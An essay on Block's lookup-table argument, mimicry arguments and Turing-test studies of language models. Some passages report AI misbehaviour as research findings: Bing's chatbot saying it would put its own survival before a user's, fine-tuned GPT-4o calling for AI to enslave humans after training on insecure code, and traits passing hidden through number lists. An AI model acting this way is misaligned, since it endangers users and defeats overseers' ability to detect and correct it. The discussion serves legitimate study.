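In *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He argues that the example supports some version of behaviourism. On this view, which he credits to Wittgenstein, "there may be chaos inside" as far as psychology is concerned.

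This reply works only if something is wrong with the way the machine talks, but Block has stipulated that everything it says is sensible. Some faults would show up outside a single interview. If the tree holds one reply per remark, two judges who type the same things will get identical conversations, and McDermott points out that they might catch the machine by comparing them. The machine also has no information about that morning's news and no replies stored for use after its hour is up.

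Each of these faults can be fixed with a still more absurd table. The programmers can treat a series of interviews as one long interview, simulate a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years, or build a robot whose table covers every possible pattern of input to its senses. On the time limit, Block points out that no human could pass a test lasting 500 years. If improving the lookup machine's behaviour never makes it a thinker, then something other than its behaviour must explain why it doesn't think. Ben-Yami's reply therefore seems to fail against the imaginary machine. It is more useful as advice to real judges, because the behaviour most likely to expose stored answers may lie outside any single transcript.

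McDermott defends the machine itself. He imagines that its replies come from an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind, rather than from human writers. An automatic procedure could run the model on every possible input and store the results, much as programmers speed up software by calculating answers in advance. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimised version of the model, and that anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the table with them too.

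That last step is doubtful, because looking up an answer calculated in advance doesn't repeat the calculation. A child who reads 312 from a printed table isn't multiplying, even if the printer's computer did. If there was any thinking about the judge's remark, it happened earlier, while the model was running to calculate the answers. But McDermott is right that we can't tell how much intelligence went into making a table from how simple it is to use.

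### Shieber's argument from compression

Shieber calls Block's argument the strongest yet against the Turing test and accepts that the lookup machine is conceivable and unintelligent. But he argues that a good test could still rule it out, if we assume the witness is not larger than the universe.

He first has to infer a general capacity from a few conversations. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, red probably covers more than half of the board. Similarly, suppose judges choose *k* test conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine answers sensibly in three quarters of them. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of it doing this well would be below e^(−*k*/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

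Shieber next considers how much storage a machine that only stores replies would need for such a capacity. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. A store of *N* bits therefore runs out after about log₂ *N* characters. Shieber generously assumes that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, which would last the machine about 670 characters, or 140 words. That is less than a minute of normal speech, or three and a half minutes of typing at 40 words a minute. Covering only half of the possible conversations would extend the limit by just one character.

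The limit would change little if the physics were wrong. With 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the machine would still run out after about 800 words. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, recalculated the limit for a machine that fills the universe and got 37 seconds of speech, or 27 seconds after accounting for the time signals take to travel from the store to the judge. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

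So any physically possible machine that can hold sensible conversations on any topic for longer than this must generate its replies by a procedure much shorter than a list of them. Passing the test is then evidence of more than storage, though Block's example seemed to show that it could not be.

The argument is convincing, but it requires judges to choose topics at random. Real conversations cluster around greetings, jobs and the weather, and a modest store of replies could cover a large share of them. Shieber acknowledges a related problem, the "cooked demo", in which a questioner who stays on topics that the programmers prepared for will produce an impressive transcript that proves nothing.

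Compression is also not the same as thought. Shieber says he has not shown that the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence, only that Block's argument against it fails. Shieber's conclusion requires the further premise that anything able to converse so widely from so small a store is intelligent.

### A limit on storage is a condition on the inside

Block had anticipated part of this. In 1978, Dennett suggested to him that intelligence is the ability to converse sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, which would exclude the lookup machine. Block replied that anyone who adds this condition concedes his case for psychologism, because how much a machine stores and searches is a fact about its internal processing.

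He is right about that, and Shieber doesn't deny it. Shieber argues that a condition on the inside may have consequences we can observe from outside. Weighing a sealed suitcase, for example, can show that it isn't full of lead. As Shieber puts it, "Block is right, yet Dennett may be too". Block's and Shieber's claims can both be true because Block's is about what intelligence depends on, while Shieber's is about what a judge can find out.

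Block also doubted that a limit on storage would exclude every mindless machine. He imagined a computer that works out the movements of all the particles in your body and so predicts what your fingers would type. It could continue for years by solving the same equations, without needing a table that grows exponentially. Block thought that this computer would mimic your philosophy without doing any philosophy itself. But he called the case only "arguably" one of unintelligence, and it is far less clear than the toaster case, because the computer would track every event in your brain, including whatever events make you intelligent. Block also imagined a similar robot that answers by consulting a theory of your psychology. Shieber reports that in 2002 Block conceded that this passage "goes too far".

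### Searle's Chinese room

Writers often mention Block's machine together with the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which Chinese speakers take for fluent answers even though he understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also just manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concludes that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding.

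According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that the man would share in any understanding of Chinese in his head, which defenders of the systems reply deny.

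Searle objects to every program, whereas Block objects only to programs whose processing is too simple. They would agree about the Chinese room if its rulebook were a list of stored conversations. If the rules instead reproduced the rich processing of a human mind, Searle would still deny that the room understood anything. Block might well disagree, since he claims that some symbol-manipulating systems operated by little people are intelligent. His argument does not depend on Searle's, to which he published a reply in 1980.

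### Language models and the table

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, write that to philosophers who have long worked on AI, the language model GPT-4 can seem like "a thought experiment come to life". They mean Block's thought experiment. Block's machine and GPT-4 both raise the question of whether humanlike talk shows intelligence, but a language model is too small to be a table of conversations. Suppose a model contains a trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Shieber's calculation, a pure lookup machine of that size could only handle conversations of up to 44 characters, or about nine words. A model that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge brings up must therefore be doing something other than looking up stored conversations.

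A language model calculates which words are likely to come next by applying the same stored numbers to every conversation, including conversations that nobody has had before. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a 2023 forum post, objects to describing such models as "just" massive look-up tables, citing evidence that they can learn general algorithms and use internal representations of the world.

Block's counterexample therefore does not apply to language models, but they do not automatically meet his standard. He suggested that a combination of stored replies and tricks might do as well in a test as most people. A language model could recall the answer to a familiar riddle word for word and work out the answer to a new one, and both answers would look equally clever to the judge. Whether the processing behind a given answer is rich enough depends on the particular model and cannot be determined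 from its size alone.

Block's complaint about echoes is also harder to apply to a language model than to his lookup machine. Some programmer thought of any pun the lookup machine makes, but there may be no such person for a language model's pun, because nobody wrote a reply for that point in that conversation. People did, however, write the enormous amount of text from which the model learned what a good reply looks like.

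## The case that imitation weakens the evidence

Training adjusts a language model's stored numbers to improve its predictions of text that people wrote. If training goes well, the model's own output will read like human writing, whether or not the process inside the model resembles human thought. Some critics infer that human-sounding talk is weaker evidence when it comes from a machine that learned to talk by copying people. These critics don't need to know what the machine's mechanism is, whereas Block had to show that his lookup machine's mechanism was too simple to be intelligent.

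### The viceroy and the monarch

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) make a careful philosophical version of this argument in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They write about consciousness, but the reasoning applies to any inner feature we normally infer from what someone says.

Schwitzgebel and Pober start with an example from biology. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators learn to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern, which protects them because predators already avoid monarchs. A viceroy might also be toxic, but anyone who knows this history can't conclude that from its wings alone. They note that the real relationship between the two species is more complicated than this standard story.

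All mimicry, they argue, involves an original, a mimic and a receiver. The original has a visible trait that normally indicates some further feature, as a monarch butterfly's wings indicate poison. The mimic has a similar trait because of how the receiver reacts to the resemblance. A cloud that looks like a dog isn't a mimic, since nobody's reaction explains its shape. The receiver needn't be fooled; a parrot's owner, for example, knows that no person is talking. A toy that plays the word "hello" when a child switches it on is a simple mimic. When a person says the word, it indicates an intention to greet someone, but the toy plays it only because its designer knew how children would hear it.

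The argument can then be put in three steps:

1. When a mimic has a trait because of how a receiver will react to it, the trait alone doesn't normally justify inferring the feature that it indicates in the original.
2. Many AI systems, including current language models, show the outward signs of consciousness for this kind of reason.
3. So we can't infer that these systems are conscious from signs that would justify the inference in people.

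The first step follows almost directly from what mimicry is, but the second is more open to dispute. Schwitzgebel and Pober support it by describing pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns only to predict human text. When asked for the capital of California, a language model answers "Sacramento" because people write that. If the texts it learned from had named another city, the model would name that city too, even if Sacramento were still the capital.

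A schoolchild in London who learned a distant country's capital from an atlas also relied on text. So does most of what anybody knows about distant places, and we still call it knowledge. Schwitzgebel and Pober draw a better contrast with how children first learn words. A child who hears "blicket" in the presence of a blicket and repeats it usually does so because they have understood that the word refers to the object. Children also cry without copying anyone else's unhappiness.

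Pretraining is also only the first stage. Developers then reward models for correct answers and completed tasks, and Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that this makes the models less purely mimics. They write that the argument would no longer apply to models that learned mainly by engaging directly with the world. The argument therefore already applies more strongly to some outputs than to others. If a model writes valid proofs because training rewarded valid proofs, the proofs are good evidence of mathematical ability. If the same model says that it is delighted to help, it is much more likely to be saying so because people say such things and users like to hear them. Casual conversation in a Turing test contains much more of the second kind of talk than the first. The machine often also has a persona prompt telling it what sort of person to imitate, so the judge is the kind of receiver that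 the argument describes.

Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that what language models say doesn't show whether they are conscious, and that an entity's history affects what we are justified in believing about it. They would presume that an alien who stepped out of a spaceship and greeted us was conscious, because its behaviour didn't come from copying ours and it would be strange luck if humans were the only sophisticated species with experiences. They would not presume the same of a robot that behaved just as well but came from a factory that builds imitations of people.

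*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if we doubt that a machine is conscious even though it behaves flawlessly in every interaction, consistency requires us to doubt other people too. The paper's reasoning is that such doubt must rest on "something outside the interaction", which it identifies with metaphysical commitments. But knowledge of how something came to exist is also outside the interaction, and it isn't a metaphysical commitment. We can therefore doubt the machine because of its origin without doubting other people, just as a shopkeeper can refuse a perfect-looking banknote from a known forger without doubting every other note in the till.

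### How training changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much difference imitation could make. The hypothesis is that a machine is human-like inside, meaning that it reaches its answers by much the same kind of steps as a person. The evidence is that it sounds human. In this example, the hypothesis has a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, before anyone talks to the machine. All the numbers here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

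| | Machine that developed without human speech | Machine trained on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sounding human if human-like inside | 90% | 99% |
| Chance of sounding human if not | 0.09% | 90% |
| Ratio of the two chances | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Odds afterwards | 1,000 to 9 | 1.1 to 9 |
| Probability that it is human-like inside | about 99% | about 11% |

We can imagine explorers finding the first machine, which developed without any contact with humans. When they translate its language, they discover that it gossips, changes the subject when embarrassed and loses its place in long stories. This would be an amazing coincidence unless the machine worked rather like us, so the evidence raises our confidence that it does from 10 per cent almost to certainty.

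Training on human text mainly changes the second row. An unfamiliar mechanism may start by producing gibberish, but training adjusts it until its output resembles ours. Machines unlike us inside then sound human nearly as often as machines like us, so the ratio falls towards 1. Further conversations add little evidence. Even if ten conversations were independent evidence, each with a ratio of 1.1, they would raise the probability only to about 22 per cent.

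However, the probability never falls below the original 10 per cent, so anyone who claims that the inner workings are alien needs a further argument.

### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests that we think of a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can still say, as we naturally do, that it "believes" or "wants" things without taking those words literally.

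Their account concerns base models, which have only been pretrained. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by giving it the opening of a script that describes a helpful assistant and includes sample dialogue. The user's words become the next lines, and the model continues the script with what such an assistant would plausibly say. As the conversation goes on, it can overwrite the original description, so a user can coax the model into a different role. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and colleagues explain that most characters who say "I" in the training text are humans who don't want to die, and that stories about AI systems fighting for survival are also common.

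The game of twenty questions shows how a script can mislead. A person playing it chooses an object and then answers yes-or-no questions about it. A base model told to think of an object generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, without ever choosing an object. If the user gives up, the model names something that fits all the answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model might name something else that fits equally well, such as a goldfish instead of a hamster. Shanahan and colleagues point out that this couldn't happen if the model had settled on an object at the start.

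Anyone who read only the first transcript would assume that the witness had been thinking of a hamster all along. That would be true of a human player who gave the same answers, but it wasn't true of the model. As the paper notes in a footnote, the failure is easy to fix by letting the model write down an object where the user can't see it. Many current systems produce hidden reasoning before they reply. But the example still shows clearly that ordinary, sensible answers can suggest an inner state that isn't there.

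Shanahan and colleagues apply the same idea to the characters a model plays. In their account, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one in advance. Each new line narrows the range, as in improvised theatre. They write that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down", and they deny that a scheming agent with its own goals is choosing the parts.

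This denial goes further than their examples support. The game of twenty questions shows that the model hadn't made one particular choice, but plenty of other things could still be going on inside it. They also say it is unclear how well the picture holds after further training, which may blur the line between the model and its characters. The chatbots people normally use have all had a lot of further training. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan's follow-up, is more open and allows that investigators might find mechanisms behind an AI agent's mimicry that are functionally equivalent to those behind human behaviour.

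### The actress in the bar

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, agrees that the character isn't the machine but has a different view of what produces the character. He compares a language model to an alien actress. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to the book he wrote with Nate Soares, explains the comparison by describing an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She has to learn them as individuals, just as a language model has to predict particular people's words rather than an average person's.

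The actress would become very good at acting drunk without becoming drunk. Drunkenness would make her worse at her job, since she might forget whether she was predicting Alice or Carol. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model predicting reports of drug trips would likewise do worse if its own processing became scrambled. It might start predicting that an English speaker would continue in Chinese.

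A human actress can draw on her own experience of anger when she plays an angry woman. People often predict each other the same way, by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because human brains have the same basic structure. A language model doesn't share that structure when its training begins. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't expect it to learn about anger by becoming angry, and they think that what lies behind the character it plays "isn't very human-like at all".

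Yudkowsky had already made a related argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, an essay of April 2023. If you make up a string of nonsense words, such as "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo," it is a human utterance whatever words you choose, because you are human. Predicting "mongo" from the first three words is far harder. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting people is a different and more difficult task than being a person, so it would be surprising if a model came to think as people do in order to predict them.

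The essay also weakens the evidence from mistakes, such as the 78 that pointed to long multiplication. Yudkowsky's actress can predict your errors and act them out on stage without being as error-prone as you are. Turing expected a programmer to add deliberate mistakes, but a language model can learn human mistakes during its ordinary training.

Being one person may make it harder to predict millions of people. If so, a machine's ability to pass as a drunk, a nun or a teenager on request might be slight evidence that it does not work like any of them internally.

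The argument is weakest in its step from the training task to the mechanism. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, one reader objected that it establishes only that the training task is prediction, while its title and ending make a claim about what the resulting models are. A difference in task is a reason to expect some difference in mechanism, but we can't infer from it how large that difference will be. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that people described at the same level are predictors too, because the brain predicts its next sensory input. Nobody takes this to show that people don't really think. Both people and models can also be described at other levels.

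### The reply from prediction

Yudkowsky's essay contains the beginnings of the best reply to the mimicry argument. It credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow". Much of what produces the text is human thought. Suppose two engineers are arguing in writing about whether a bridge will hold, and a model has to predict the next line. It will do better if it can work out whether the bridge will hold, what each engineer has overlooked, and which of them hates to back down. As Shieber's calculation showed, it can't rely on a stored copy of the conversation. Learning to imitate might therefore produce mechanisms that serve the same functions as the engineers' thinking.

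This reply challenges the 90 per cent figure in the table. Perhaps unfamiliar mechanisms are bad at predicting people, however long they train, and only 9 per cent of them sound human for long. The ratio is then 99 to 9, or 11, and the probability that the machine is human-like inside rises from 10 to 55 per cent. The dispute therefore depends on how many different kinds of mechanism could learn to predict people well enough to sound human.

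Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that the easiest way to imitate a feature is sometimes to have it. If the easiest way for a butterfly to grow a monarch's wings were to make a chemical that happened to be poisonous, the viceroy, which mimics the monarch, would be poisonous too. Similarly, they say, the obvious way to behave reliably as if you had a long-term memory is to have one. How much a mimic needs depends on how discerning its audience is. A child is happy with a toy that plays "hello", and ELIZA's users were satisfied with a few keyword tricks, but only the real thing would satisfy a perfectly discerning audience. Pretraining is stricter than a five-minute test because it scores the model's predictions word by word over an enormous range of subjects.

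*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue posted on an internet forum, tests the actress comparison against a case that researchers understand in detail. (Shoggoths are monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and the word is now a joke name for whatever lies behind a chatbot's friendly mask.) One speaker, Simplicia, asks why the story about the bar doesn't also prove that a network can learn to predict the answers to sums without doing any arithmetic. Her example is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers trained small networks on some of these sums, using a prime number of "hours", and the networks then solved sums they hadn't seen. When the researchers looked inside, they found a working procedure, which in one network placed the numbers around a circle and used trigonometry to calculate the answer.

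Her opponent, Doomimir, replies that doing a sum takes only the knowledge of how to do it, whereas being drunk involves more than knowing how drunks behave. It is hard to see how a system could keep predicting correct sums, sound inferences or good chess moves without some procedure for working them out, but predicting what a homesick sailor will write doesn't obviously require being homesick. The reply from prediction is therefore much stronger for reasoning than for feelings, which matters a good deal if the Turing test is about thinking.

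Even when a network adds numbers, it needn't use our procedure. Simplicia mentions that a network with a slightly different design learned another method, which averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line joining 3 and 9. The network uses that line to find the answer. Both networks do real arithmetic on the same task but follow different steps, so even a perfect score doesn't settle whether two processes are equivalent.

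Different systems can learn similar structure from messier material. Word2vec and FastText are programs that represent each word as a list of numbers. Researchers ran them on different collections of text and got lists that look nothing alike. But when each word is described by how similar its list is to the lists for certain reference words, the two sets of results match closely. Simplicia takes this to show that English itself fixes much of the structure that a system must learn. This gives some support to the reply from prediction, although the researchers compared the machines only with each other, not with people.

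### What "it only imitates" leaves out

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) criticises two arguments for explaining away the apparent minds of language models. The first is that their humanlike abilities break down when the situation changes. The second is that their behaviour can be explained by how it arose, as in "it only says that because it learned to predict text". The paper argues that neither is decisive and that both tend to assume what they are supposed to prove.

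Explaining a model's statement by its training doesn't rule out that the model said it because it believes it, unless training can't produce beliefs. Whether training can do so is the point in dispute. Similarly, natural selection can explain why parents comfort their children, but this doesn't show that parents don't love their children, because selection may have worked by making parents loving.

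*Deflating Deflationism* goes on to defend a modest position, on which we can attribute mental states to a language model if those states don't require much metaphysically. Belief might qualify if it mainly depends on how stored information guides behaviour. Consciousness requires more, and the position doesn't commit us to attributing it to a model.

The criticism works against people who conclude that nothing is there because the model imitates. Shanahan and colleagues do this when they write that there is "no-one at home". Yudkowsky and Soares come close when they imagine a model trained only on humanity's kindest words and say that its kindness "wouldn't be real". The criticism does not apply to Schwitzgebel and Pober, who claim only that the talk is poor evidence. If someone believes that training produced the real thing, they would ask for a separate reason to think so, and the reply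 from prediction is an attempt to give one.

### From manner to conduct

People who use a language model need to know how it will behave, whatever is inside it. Shanahan and colleagues warn that an acted part can have real effects, since a user who is talked into sending money to a chatbot's swindler character is no better off because the chatbot was only playing a part. With people we know, manner is a fair guide to behavior. Someone who has been considerate for years is unlikely to sabotage your work tomorrow, and if they do, we can usually understand why. The same might seem to hold for a chatbot with a steady character.

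Two experiments from 2025 suggest that the guide is less reliable for machines. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI in Berkeley, co-authored both.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved as helpful assistants and trained them further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the extra training used secure code, or when the insecure code came with an educational reason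 for it.

The model's talk of enslavement after training on insecure code may come from imitating a malicious person rather than from an alien mind behind a friendly manner, although losing that manner so easily at first suggests the latter. The educational examples support the imitation explanation because they also contained insecure code, but a different kind of person would write them. A teacher shows students a security hole to warn them, while someone who hides one in a stranger's program is malicious and will probably say unpleasant things on other subjects too.

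In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed this kind of explanation into a theory called the persona selection model. It treats language models as "actors or authors capable of simulating a vast repertoire of characters", including the assistant. On this view, extra training shifts the model towards characters who would behave as the training examples do.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on bad examples made this pattern more active. Artificially strengthening it caused a normal model to give malicious answers, and suppressing it in a retrained model made such answers rarer. This directly supports the idea that at least part of the change in behavior after training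 depends on something the model learned from human characters, and someone who knew such characters from novels could have predicted the direction of that change.

This counts against the idea that the bad behaviour came from inhuman goals already present behind the assistant. It counts much less against the actress comparison as a whole, since an actress who switches from playing the nurse to playing the poisoner also behaves in a recognisably human way. The finding shows that human-like characters help control what the model does, but not how the model produces those characters. The speed of the change is also unlike ordinary human life, where a few thousand exercises don't usually transform a person's character.

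The second experiment is harder to describe in terms of character. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and then had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, and it picked up the preference. When the animal was the owl, a student based on a small version of GPT-4.1 named it as its favourite about 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent before the training. Students built on a different underlying model from the teacher's generally didn't pick up the preference, which suggests that the numbers didn't contain a message that any reader could learn to decode.

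No person would come to love owls by studying lists of numbers that an owl-lover had continued. After training on such lists, the student model gives answers that sound ordinary, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one that begins "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" A judge who read that answer would naturally imagine a history of pets and affection, although the real cause would be the three-digit numbers in the training data.

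Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also in a smaller Qwen model, and other researchers have found it in one of Google's Gemma models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it comes from LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and adjusting a small added set. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it retrains models for its customers, so the paper concentrates on open models, whose training outsiders can control. If the paper is right, subliminal learning is evidence about LoRA more than about language models in general. But developers use LoRA widely, and someone who checked such a student's training data for signs of an obsession with cats would still find only numbers.

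## What judges go by when they take a machine for a person

Dennett trusted the Turing test because a judge can ask about anything. The value of a pass therefore depends on what judges actually ask and how they interpret the answers. The fullest evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Jones and Bergen first released their results as a preprint in March 2025.

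### A thousand five-minute games

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, recruited 126 psychology students there and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, a judge used a split screen to chat with two witnesses at once, a machine and another participant. The machine's replies were delayed according to the length of the messages, so speed didn't give it away. After at most five minutes, the judge chose the witness they thought was human and explained why. Each participant judged four games and served as the human witness in four more. They played 1,023 games in all, and a typical conversation had only about eight messages.

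The machines were three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1) and the 1960s program ELIZA. Some of the models received a minimal prompt, which told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. It also gave them recent news and facts that the human witnesses would know, such as how much the study paid. Others received a persona prompt, which added a character to play: a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this character after trying five prompts on seven models.

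The table shows each machine's win rate, the percentage of games in which the judge picked it as the human. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Machine | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
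| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. They included ELIZA because a machine could meet that criterion if the judges weren't trying. Judges picked the person over ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, so most were paying attention. With the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama passed with both the students and the online workers, and GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance. With the minimal prompt, both models failed with the students. They technically passed with the online workers, but about 75 games per model are too few to distinguish a win rate of 42 or 47 per cent from 50.

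### Small talk, style and ignorance

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking what the witness did for a living or had done that day. In half of the games, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19 per cent, they asked outright whether the witness was human. In only 12 per cent did they test knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's imagined judge did with chess and arithmetic.

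Judges most often cited linguistic style, such as a typo or more "humanly" language, which made up 27 per cent of their reasons. Another 23 per cent concerned the flow of the conversation, such as one witness repeatedly avoiding questions. Many judges could report only a gut feeling.

Some of the more accurate verdicts were based on a witness's ignorance. One judge picked a witness as the human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know". Turing had expected a machine to get sums wrong on purpose, but a language model must hide much more to pass as human, because it knows more than any one person about almost every subject. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because models learn from so much writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. This fits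 the mimicry argument, since a model can sound human on these subjects by repeating what people say.

Neither judges' knowledge of language models nor how often they used chatbots predicted their accuracy consistently across the two groups.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. In 1950, a lack of intelligence may have seemed the main thing that would give a machine away. Machines have since become so good at maths and chess that judges look for social differences instead. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an article about the study, Bergen explains that the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by showing how much they knew.

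Dennett's argument relied on judges using their freedom to ask hard and varied questions. Most of these judges made small talk, such as asking how someone's day was going, so the machines' passes give his argument little support.

### How ELIZA wins a quarter of its games

Judges sometimes take even a simple program like ELIZA for a person. ELIZA recognises keywords and applies rules attached to them (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). Its best-known script makes it talk like a caricature of a psychotherapist. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum later said he chose this role because it made an "illusion of mutual understanding" easy to create. A therapist can answer almost any remark with a question without knowing anything about its subject.

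*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes how ELIZA forms a reply. The program first swaps words such as "I" and "you". It then finds the highest-ranked keyword in the sentence and goes through that keyword's list of sentence patterns until one fits. Finally, it rearranges the pieces of the sentence into a reply. In an example from *An ontology-based chatbot for crises management* (2020), a user types "I am very unhappy these days". ELIZA replaces "I am" with "How long have you been" and keeps the end of the sentence, which produces a question about how long the user has been unhappy. If it finds no keyword, it uses a stock phrase like "Please continue."

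ELIZA's replies came from its code and script, with nothing else hidden inside. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how enthusiasts got the original code running again after about sixty years. Using the published script, they reproduced the conversation Weizenbaum printed in 1966, except in two places.

ELIZA won 31 of its 133 games, and many of the judges who took it for a person did so because it was unlike ChatGPT. They expected an AI to be polite and helpful, but ELIZA dodged every question. One judge wrote that "they were sarcastic", and another, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Their reasons don't fit the ELIZA effect, which is people's tendency to see understanding or sympathy in such a simple program.

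This also explains how ELIZA could do as well as the far more capable GPT-4o with the minimal prompt. GPT-4o probably sounded like the assistant that judges were trying to spot.

One judge taking a machine for a person is weak evidence that the machine thinks, because judges take ELIZA for a person nearly a quarter of the time, and hardly anyone believes ELIZA thinks. If a machine is taken for a person in half of a hundred games, that is much stronger evidence that it is doing more than ELIZA does, because a program with ELIZA's usual success rate would almost never do that well by luck.

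### Why other judges caught GPT-4

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 37 judges each questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, from a separate room with no time limit. All but one picked out the machine. The researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, to see how often a human deceiver succeeds. Those judges were right in 16 of 37 games, so by Turing's own comparison, the machine needed to fool more than half of its judges.

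Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why machines passed in other researchers' studies. In their own study, judges took 14 minutes on average to expose GPT-4-Turbo, but the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right.

Jones and Bergen tested the same idea by repeating their experiment with 205 online workers and a fixed limit of 15 minutes. The typical conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. ELIZA won 17 per cent of its games, down from 27 per cent among online workers in the shorter games. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59 per cent of its games with the persona prompt. Llama won 56 per cent, down from 65 per cent in the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, but they still couldn't pick out the person.

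A Finnish experiment removed the limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected GPT-5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. They asked the model itself to suggest a persona prompt, and it described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and avoids lists and "continual friendly validation". At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

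| Test | Machine and instructions | Time | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, students | GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 5 minutes | 83% of 54 |
| Jones and Bergen, students | GPT-4.5, slangy persona | 5 minutes | 31% of 107 |
| Jones and Bergen, online workers | GPT-5, slangy persona | 15 minutes | 41% of 150 |
| Temtsin and colleagues, university community | GPT-4-Turbo, student using formal language | No limit | 97% of 37 |
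| Segersven and Henttonen, Finnish volunteers | GPT-5.2, persona it wrote itself | No limit | 47% of 36 |

The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student, make grammatical errors, answer "in formal language" and seldom ask questions. Formality is a serious handicap when judges go by style. The persona also mattered in Jones and Bergen's tests, where GPT-4.5 won twice as often with one as without. In earlier tests that they cite, judges called GPT-4o human in 77 per cent of conversations when it had a persona. Those tests were easier for a machine because judges talked to one witness at a time and had no real person to compare it with.

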